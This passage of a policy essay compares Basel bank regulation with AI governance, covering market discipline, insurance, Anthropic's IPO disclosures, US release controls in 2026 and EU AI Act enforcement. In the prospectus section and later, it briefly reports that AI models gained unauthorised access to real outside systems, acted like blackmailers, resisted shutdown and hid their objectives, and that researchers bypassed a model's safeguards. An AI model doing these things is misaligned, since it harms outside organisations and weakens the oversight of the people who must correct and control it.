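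The comparison is weaker when it comes to legal powers. Members of the Basel Committee already supervised banks when they were still only exchanging information, so once they agreed on a capital ratio, most of them could apply it, or at least press their governments to. Members of the AI network, apart from the EU's AI Office, would first have to obtain powers from their legislatures or persuade another authority to use its own. They find it easier to cooperate partly because their cooperation has so few consequences.

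Central bankers sometimes agreed on views that were wrong, since they shared blind spots before 2008. Their independence is also less secure than the comparison with AI institutes may suggest. Türkiye's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. In August 2025 President Trump said he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had tried to remove a governor before, and the courts let her stay in office while they considered the case.

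A less noticed executive order, which Trump signed in February 2025, bears more directly on the Basel standards. It gave the White House more control over independent agencies, including review of their major regulations. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions, but not its supervision and regulation of banks.

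## Market penalties for unsafe banks and unsafe AI developers

Where public bodies cannot restrain an AI developer, investors, insurers and customers might do so by charging it more or leaving. This pressure, known as market discipline, has sometimes worked on banks. AI developers face it too, mainly over faults that affect their own customers.

### How lenders penalise a weak bank

The first two of Basel II's three pillars are a minimum capital ratio and review by supervisors. The third requires banks to publish their capital, risk-weighted assets and the main risks behind those assets, so that outsiders can judge a bank. Rating agencies use such figures to grade a bank's debt, and lenders use the grades and the figures to decide what interest to charge.

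The effect is strongest on wholesale funding, which a bank borrows from other banks, money-market funds and bond investors. Much of it falls due within months, and deposit insurance usually does not protect the lenders. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of wholesale funding, and lenders who doubt its capital charge it 0.2 percentage points more than its rivals:

*$100 billion × 0.2% = $200 million a year*

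Whether the bank responds depends on the cost of reassuring its lenders. If they want another $3 billion of equity, and equity costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than debt, complying costs $180 million a year and the bank still saves money by doing it. But if lenders expect the government to rescue the bank, they may charge only 0.05 percentage points extra. The penalty is then $50 million a year, so the bank saves money by not raising the equity.

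Foreign regulators can add to these market penalties. Under a 1991 US law, the Federal Reserve can bar a foreign bank from opening a branch if the bank lacks comprehensive supervision at home. Chey found that regulators in South Korea and Taiwan feared this kind of exclusion most.

### Whether markets rewarded safe banks

Investors sometimes see through mock compliance. In the late 1990s, while the Japanese authorities were keeping reported capital ratios up, international lenders charged Japanese banks extra for dollar loans. This "Japan premium" peaked at close to one percentage point. *Determinants of the Japan Premium* (Peek and Rosengren, 2001) found that the premium fell when the government took concrete steps, such as putting public money into the banks, and that announcements did little to reduce it.

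The evidence that markets reward compliance itself is weaker. *Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) compared Moody's ratings of banks' financial strength with how well their countries met the Basel Committee's principles for supervision. Banks had better ratings in countries that complied with the principles on reporting and disclosure. A later study by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, covering more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, found no reliable link between compliance and banks' risk of insolvency.

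Markets also failed to warn of the 2007–2008 crisis. Adair Turner, then chair of Britain's financial regulator, noted in his 2009 review that the price of insuring large banks' debt against default had fallen for years and reached a record low in early summer 2007, just before the crisis began. *Bank Capital* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2013) found that investors distinguished little between the shares of strong and weak banks before the crisis, but that the shares of better-capitalised large banks did better once it started.

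Expected bailouts weakened the market penalties for unsafe banks. In February 2007 Moody's gave Iceland's three largest banks its top rating, after it started giving more weight to the chance of government support. All three collapsed in October 2008, and they were far too big for Iceland to rescue. The IMF estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue was still worth up to $70 billion a year to large American banks and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area.

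Lenders and depositors may also notice a problem late and then all withdraw their money at once. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. American authorities then protected all the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit, which gave large depositors elsewhere less reason to check on their banks.

Market discipline therefore seems to require a signal that investors can read, losses that fall on the firm and its backers, and a counterparty that can leave. Before 2008, banks' lenders could leave, but the published ratios were a poor signal and lenders expected taxpayers to bear many of the losses.

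### Insurers

A detailed case for using markets to govern AI comes from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*. They examine insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks on companies, and they accept that markets alone cannot protect the public. The main candidates do unevenly on the three requirements:

| Source of pressure | Readable signal | Losses fall on the developer | Able to leave |
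|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Poor, with few past claims to learn from | Partly, since insurance moves some of them to the insurer | Yes, and some are refusing AI risks altogether |
| Government buyers | Depends on what the buyer asks for | Yes, through lost contracts | Yes |
| Business customers | Good on everyday faults, poor on rare dangers | Yes, through lost sales and promises to cover customers' losses | Often quickly |
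| Shareholders and lenders | Long disclosures with no common measure | Only up to what they invested | Shareholders can sell, but the company keeps their money |

An insurer could charge a careless AI developer more, much as a lender charges a careless bank more. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in the United States, where rising premiums led owners to fit new roofs and make other improvements. They also see cyber insurance as a precedent, because insurers can refuse customers with poor security or charge them more. However, a 2021 study by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan for the British defence think tank RUSI found that cyber insurers had so far struggled to improve their customers' security.

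Many insurers have started by trying to avoid AI risk. Older policies often covered AI by default because they did not mention it. The law firm Fenwick describes a shift towards policies that address AI explicitly, more commonly by excluding it than by covering it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It applies to any system that can create content such as text, images or code. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion that it labels "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

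Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal (2026) that by July 2026 a growing number of insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard exclusions. She expected insurers to adopt them rapidly but told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody yet knew how broad they would be. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026).

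An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder, which gives a company that uses AI some reason to be careful. But it applies to careful and careless companies alike, so outsiders can infer from it only that insurers are unsure about AI in general, not which developer is safer. A premium that varied with a company's safety practices would be far more useful. Some insurers sell separate AI cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. However, insurers have published little about what such cover costs, so it is hard to tell whether safer customers pay less.

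Frontier developers have a different problem because their possible losses are so large. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the whole amount.

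### Government and business customers

Large buyers can set safety conditions in their contracts. The US military has an annual budget of $916 billion, and Tomei and colleagues argue that its purchasing rules shape what suppliers do even outside the United States. The military's cybersecurity scheme has three levels of requirements and makes suppliers prove that they comply. Tomei and colleagues think AI contracts could work similarly.

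They also suggest borrowing from an American procedure for medical devices, in which a manufacturer gets quicker approval by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This would suit minor updates better than frontier models, since developers release a new frontier model largely because it can do things earlier ones could not.

In the most prominent use of procurement against a frontier AI developer, the US government punished a company for keeping restrictions on how its models could be used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful use of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by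 June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

This buyer left quickly and the supplier lost business, as market discipline requires. But procurement pushes a developer towards whatever the buyer wants, and a defence ministry may want fewer limits on a model.

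Business customers also have leverage. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in computing costs, some of which it must pay regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Its position is a little like that of a bank that has made long-term loans with money its lenders can withdraw next month.

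Customers also use contracts to pass their losses back to the developer. Tomei and colleagues note that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to pay a customer's legal losses, to keep up sales. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing also discloses uncapped indemnities.

Most of this pressure concerns faults that customers notice themselves. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) attributed this mainly to rivals' better models, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own models, and problems with data retention, none of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

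Tomei and colleagues use the video-call company Zoom to show that outside scrutiny can improve safety. After people found security flaws in Zoom's software early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the company hired outside firms to examine the software and introduced end-to-end encryption. Zoom's users had an obvious interest in keeping their own calls private. The US Federal Trade Commission also took action against Zoom in 2020, so customers were not the only source of pressure.

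### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 was the largest in history. Its prospectus, published on 26 October, gave investors an unusually detailed account of a frontier developer's risks. Risk factors fill about 94 pages, roughly a third of the document. Mills counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 words of risk factors in Meta's filing when it went public.

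The safety disclosures included the following:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.
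- AI models, including Anthropic's, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist shutdown.
- Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work.
- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
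- A catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any one insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry. The company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes it.

A bank supervisor would find some of this remarkably frank, but investors cannot use it as they use a capital ratio. The list gives no probabilities for the risks, and there is no common format for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google. American law makes a company liable for important omissions from its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to mention every danger. A long list may therefore reflect legal caution as much as a dangerous product. For this reason, Tomei and colleagues propose standard AI disclosures, which would do for developers roughly what the third pillar does for banks.

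Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound more like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

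The filing also presents caution as a risk to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations show that more testing is needed, and that the company warns this could hurt its competitive position. Given that warning, a shareholder could reasonably want either more safety or less.

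### How the shares traded

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite was down 2.3% in early trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. They then recovered quickly, rising 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

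On 4 December, Anthropic's shares reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The day's high was about 68% above the previous week's low.

There is little evidence that the shares fell because investors had finally read the safety risk factors, or that they recovered because investors had stopped caring about safety. The reason for the fall on 24 November was "not immediately clear", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called it "the real price discovery", while three other firms stayed positive. Part of the later rise may have come from funds that track the Nasdaq-100, which have to buy the index's members.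 Anthropic was due to join the index on 21 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026).

Even if the share price had been steady, it would not show how likely investors think a disaster is. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the developer avoids a disaster and nothing if it has one. An investor who puts the chance of disaster at 5% will pay $95. Another who sees no danger but expects slower growth may also pay $95. Nobody can tell from the market price which investor is setting it. Anthropic also published its safety disclosures more than three weeks before trading began, so there is no public share price from before the disclosures to compare.

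Studying many companies and events would give better evidence. A researcher could measure how developers' shares moved relative to the wider market in the hours after safety incidents, and check whether they fell further at companies with worse records. But few frontier developers have listed shares of their own, and Google's and Meta's share prices reflect large advertising businesses. Bond prices might be more informative, because lenders lose money in a disaster but gain nothing extra if a risky bet pays off, whereas shareholders do gain and may welcome some risks that lenders would not.

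Selling shares also puts less direct pressure on a company than refusing to lend puts on a bank. A bank that loses a lender has to find the money elsewhere, but a company keeps its cash when a shareholder sells to another investor. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares, but Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the flotation. He also expects its founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would limit what unhappy investors could do.

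An extreme risk may not affect the relative price of a developer's shares. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who agreed would have no particular reason to avoid Anthropic's shares, since that outcome would make every other investment worthless too.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Bank failures harm outsiders, which is partly why governments regulate bank capital. But a failing bank's shareholders and unprotected lenders usually lose money too, so their interests overlap with the public's. The overlap is much smaller in AI. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, and the developer's other customers might still be happy with the product.

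Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment with a standard formula:

*risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)*

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely returns might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. The formula counts only private returns unless someone includes harm to others. In an example where λ is zero, a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a careful release and $12 billion from a hasty one. The hasty release also has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected cost of $5 billion. If the developer ignores that cost, it chooses the hasty release. If the law makes it pay for the harm in full, its expected return from the hasty release falls to $7 billion and it chooses the careful one.

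Making developers liable is the most obvious remedy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for injuries and property damage caused by a defect even if the maker was not negligent. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Victims may still struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss, especially when a criminal misused it.

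Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer in the example can pay only $60 billion, its expected cost is $0.6 billion and the hasty release is worth $11.4 billion to it, more than the careful one. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if it revealed that the developer had risked one too large to compensate. In the example, the developer avoids $4.4 billion of expected cost. If the hasty release also carried a 10% chance of a smaller accident, extra damages of $44 billion in that case would restore the missing amount, and the company could afford them. The court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, and AI evaluators cannot yet do that with any confidence.

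Compulsory insurance is the other common proposal. It would guarantee some money for victims, and an insurer with a large sum at stake would want to inspect the developer first. But the government would have to find insurers willing to take the risk when many are trying to avoid it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, suggests four policy measures to help build an American market for AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These could bring in more capital than insurers have, though the payout may not match the actual losses.

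The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor now needs $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. A similar fund for AI would have only a few frontier developers to share its cost. American reactors also need a federal licence and undergo regular federal inspections, so their safety has never depended mainly on insurers.

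## Home jurisdictions and their power over banks and AI developers

Governments can penalize firms in ways that investors and insurers cannot, and the government of a firm's home jurisdiction, where it has its headquarters, can usually impose the heaviest penalties. A few governments with large financial centres also put pressure on other countries' banks, which helped Basel I spread. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States, and are even more geographically concentrated than the leading banks were. In 2026 the US government showed how much power this gives it, but it did not use that power to support an international standard.

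### The agreement of 1987

In the 1980s, a regulator who acted alone in raising capital requirements risked losing business to countries that did not raise theirs. Japanese banks, which generally held less capital than American ones, captured over a third of international lending during the decade. In 1983 Congress told American regulators to strengthen their banks' capital and to encourage other governments to do the same, but talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly.

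The United States and Britain then went ahead by themselves. According to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), they reached agreement after three months of discussions, in response to growing demands from international banks for more consistent rules. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), published on 8 January, gave assets one of five risk weights, from 0% for cash to 100% for ordinary company loans. It also covered promises that did not appear on a bank's balance sheet, for example by counting a $10 million commercial letter of credit as a $5 million loan.

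The two countries disagreed on some points. British banks would weight loans to local authorities at 25%, while American banks would weight most such loans at 50%. Two of the three American regulators also objected to the treatment of government bonds. But the proposal was complete enough for others to copy, and its drafters hoped it would "provide a basis which other countries can follow".

Other countries had good reason to follow it, because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. The Basel Committee published its own draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988. The accord kept the basic design and again used five weights.

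Scholars disagree about whether this was leadership or coercion. Kapstein, cited earlier on expertise, thinks that the United States and Britain used their market power to solve a problem that other countries shared. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that not everyone gained, because American politicians proposed the accord for domestic reasons and used it to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their account, other governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

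Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) argues more generally that the governments with the largest home markets decide whether a global standard succeeds. If these governments agree but many smaller countries object, they write the standard in a small club and press the rest to adopt it. If they disagree, rival standards are likely.

The disagreement matters for compliance because a country that gains from a standard may keep to it without outside pressure, whereas one that was pushed into it has a reason to comply only on paper. Japan's treatment of its weak banks in the 1990s fits Oatley and Nabors's account fairly well, though the size of the banks' losses may explain it just as well.

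### Home and host supervisors

An international bank has a home supervisor, in the country of its headquarters, and a host supervisor in each other country where it operates. The Basel Committee first divided the work between them in 1975. Under its rules, the home supervisor is mainly responsible for the solvency of foreign branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. The host has more responsibility for subsidiaries, which are separate companies with their own capital. In 1983 the Committee added that the home supervisor should look at the whole group, to stop banks from hiding losses in other countries.

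The arrangement failed with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, it ran much of its business from London, and no supervisor oversaw the whole group. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after uncovering a huge fraud. The following year the Basel Committee said that every international bank should have a capable home supervisor, and that a host country could restrict or refuse a bank that lacked one.

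The United States had already put a similar condition into law in 1991. The same law required a formal comparison of foreign capital standards with the Basel accord, and the Federal Reserve and Treasury provided it in their *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992). A foreign government that wanted its banks to expand in America therefore had an interest in having rules the Federal Reserve would recognise as adequate.

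A host still depends heavily on the home supervisor. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits through branches in Britain and the Netherlands, but supervisors in Reykjavik were responsible for its solvency. When it failed in 2008, the British and Dutch governments paid their savers and spent years trying to recover the money.

Home and host governments have not agreed how to divide the work of overseeing AI. No rule obliges the American centre to examine a model on behalf of other countries, share its results, or admit a foreign institute to the tests. Britain's institute tested several Anthropic models before release, but Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use. The institute had tested the predecessor,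 Mythos 5, and had recently reported that that model took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Neither side has explained why the newer model was treated differently. A British bank supervisor who lost this sort of access to an American bank's London subsidiary could revoke the subsidiary's licence, but the institute does not license AI developers.

### How concentrated AI is

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as frontier developers. The gap with China may be fairly small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivals more expensive American systems, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating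 Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Three older sources show where AI resources are located. Stanford University's AI Index counted notable new models by country for 2024. Epoch AI estimated each country's share of the computing power in a sample of AI supercomputers as of March 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated where the factories able to make the most advanced logic chips were in 2022.

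| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 |
| AI supercomputing power, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| Capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, 2022 | Almost none | Almost none | Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% |

These figures are a rough guide. The supercomputer sample covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and factories in Arizona have since started making advanced chips. American companies also design most of the AI chips that Taiwan makes, which gives the US government some control over where the chips go.

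The United States and China could apply a standard to almost all the leading AI developers, and the United States alone could apply it to the top three. Basel I needed about a dozen countries, because Japan, Germany, France and others all had large international banks. An AI agreement might therefore need fewer signatories, but a single refusal would weaken it far more.

A few other governments have some leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But blocking exports of these machines only slows down the buyer and does not let a government check how a developer tests its models. Most other countries have neither leading developers nor a critical part of the supply chain, so they depend on what the home governments decide.

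### The American release controls of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave a small group of mainly American companies a preview. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order also said that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing.

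On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive from the US government on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

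The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that result. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

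On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but limited its release to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress quotes the company as saying that it did so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

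### What the controls prove about leverage

The June directive removed a model from use worldwide within hours. No bank supervisor outside the United States has comparable power over an American bank, and no member of the AI institute network has it over an American developer.

OpenAI's case suggests that the government did not always need to issue an order. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release, and the company agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to its rival. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. Foreign banks were in a similar position in 1987, when they knew that Washington and London could apply the new rules to them. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was already discussing its plans with the government.

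This does not show that the United States would use its power to enforce a common standard. In 1987 its regulators published a formula that other countries could read and apply. In June 2026 the government acted on one report about one model, and other companies could not tell what would have satisfied the government. Anthropic complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

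The directive also barred only foreigners from using the model. Americans could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to tell the two groups apart. An international safety standard, by contrast, would protect people in every country from a dangerous model. The directive did not stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models.

The government's motives were also unclear. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment for Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the directive by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

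Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent legal process. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let the courts review such decisions. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a pattern of broad executive discretion. Such discretion lets a government act quickly but leaves other governments without definite rules to copy.

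After the controls, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its most advanced models, faster information about failed safeguards, and computing power for government tests. It made these promises to one government, and the institute network has no right to what was promised. In July the administration was also discussing voluntary release standards with developers, including who should get access abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

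### Market access in the European Union

A jurisdiction without leading developers can still set conditions on firms that want to sell there, as American bank regulators do with foreign banks. The European Union is the best example in AI, because it has a large market and a law that applies to foreign companies.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide effect of EU rules the Brussels effect. It depends partly on companies finding it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Whether AI developers find it cheaper depends on the rule. Training a second model for Europe would be expensive, so a rule about training could change the model that everyone uses. A rule about release is easier to confine to Europe, because the developer can block European users.

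Suppose a developer makes €4 billion a year in profit from European customers. If a testing rule costs it €500 million a year, it will comply. If the rule also delays its worldwide release and costs it €5 billion, the developer will do better to leave Europe or offer an older model there.

Italy showed in 2023 that the threat of losing a market can work. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check, modest changes that cost far less than losing the market.

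The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Commission's AI Office soon began to use these powers. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers of the riskiest models had to answer additional questions. In September, after several AI agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall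 AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents.

The EU's earlier attempts to examine Mythos show why legal powers matter. The Commission had asked for access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesman told reporters the August powers would secure access to Mythos if necessary. Anthropic then decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The approaching deadline may have influenced this decision, but the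 company did not say so.

Less than two weeks later, Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded that the EU was "queuing" for access and that the United States could deny it access overnight. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

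### Where market access fails

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. The European Commission can order the developer to stop offering the model, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have. A developer that gives its model away would also lose little revenue by leaving Europe. CEPS suggests putting duties on the platforms that distribute model files, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This would make a dangerous model harder to find, but people could still share it through other sites or send copies directly.

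The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, and it excludes most research, testing and development before that point. A developer could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for months before the Commission had clear authority over it. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the current investigation raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also contest how far the Act reaches. The home government can pass a law to regulate work inside the company, but a host government needs some connection to its own market.

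In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images from the EU, blaming the unpredictable regulatory environment. Such a decision deprives European users of a product without making the model any safer elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 raises a similar problem, because only selected American organisations can use it. The Commission might still be able to claim authority over it because it shares its underlying system with the widely available Fable 5.1, but that argument has not yet succeeded.

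Staying out of a host country's market is a less effective way to avoid its rules in banking than in AI. A bank that stays out of London cannot take deposits from Londoners, which also keeps out a good part of the risk. But a criminal can use an AI model to attack a hospital in a country where the developer has never sold anything.

### When the dominant jurisdiction falls behind

The largest financial centre can slow a standard down as well as spread it. Other regulators have been reluctant to finish the last part of Basel III before the United States does. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version to 2027, partly because it did not know what the United States would do. The European Commission delayed its market-risk rules because it did not want European banks to face stricter requirements than their American competitors. In 1987, Britain and the United States used the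 same fear of unequal competition to push other countries into raising their capital requirements.

The United States has already pulled back from some cooperation on AI. When officials reportedly stopped the American centre from publishing its evaluations, other governments lost a source of information about models they could not always test themselves.

If the United States left the Basel Committee, the remaining members could still apply the standards to their own banks, many of which are among the largest in the world. Without the United States or China, the members of an AI agreement would have few frontier developers of their own to regulate. They could bar American models from their markets, but their own companies would then lose access to some of the best models.

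## Peer pressure among governments and among companies

No other government can force the United States to finish implementing Basel III, but the other members of the Basel Committee can publish a poor grade for its rules. Members have graded one another since 2012, and the results show fairly well how much embarrassment can achieve. In AI, most of the comparable pressure falls on companies, and much of it comes from outsiders.

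### How the Basel Committee grades its members

The Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) has two parts. Members report whether they have adopted each standard on time, and officials from other countries check whether the adopted rules match the Basel text. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps of each check, which takes about a year.

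The country under review first compares its own rules with the standard. The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank, and the secretariat recruits assessors from other jurisdictions. The assessors go through the Basel text line by line, counting only domestic rules that bind banks. One assessor flags every rule that is not clearly compliant, and a second removes differences in wording that have no practical effect.

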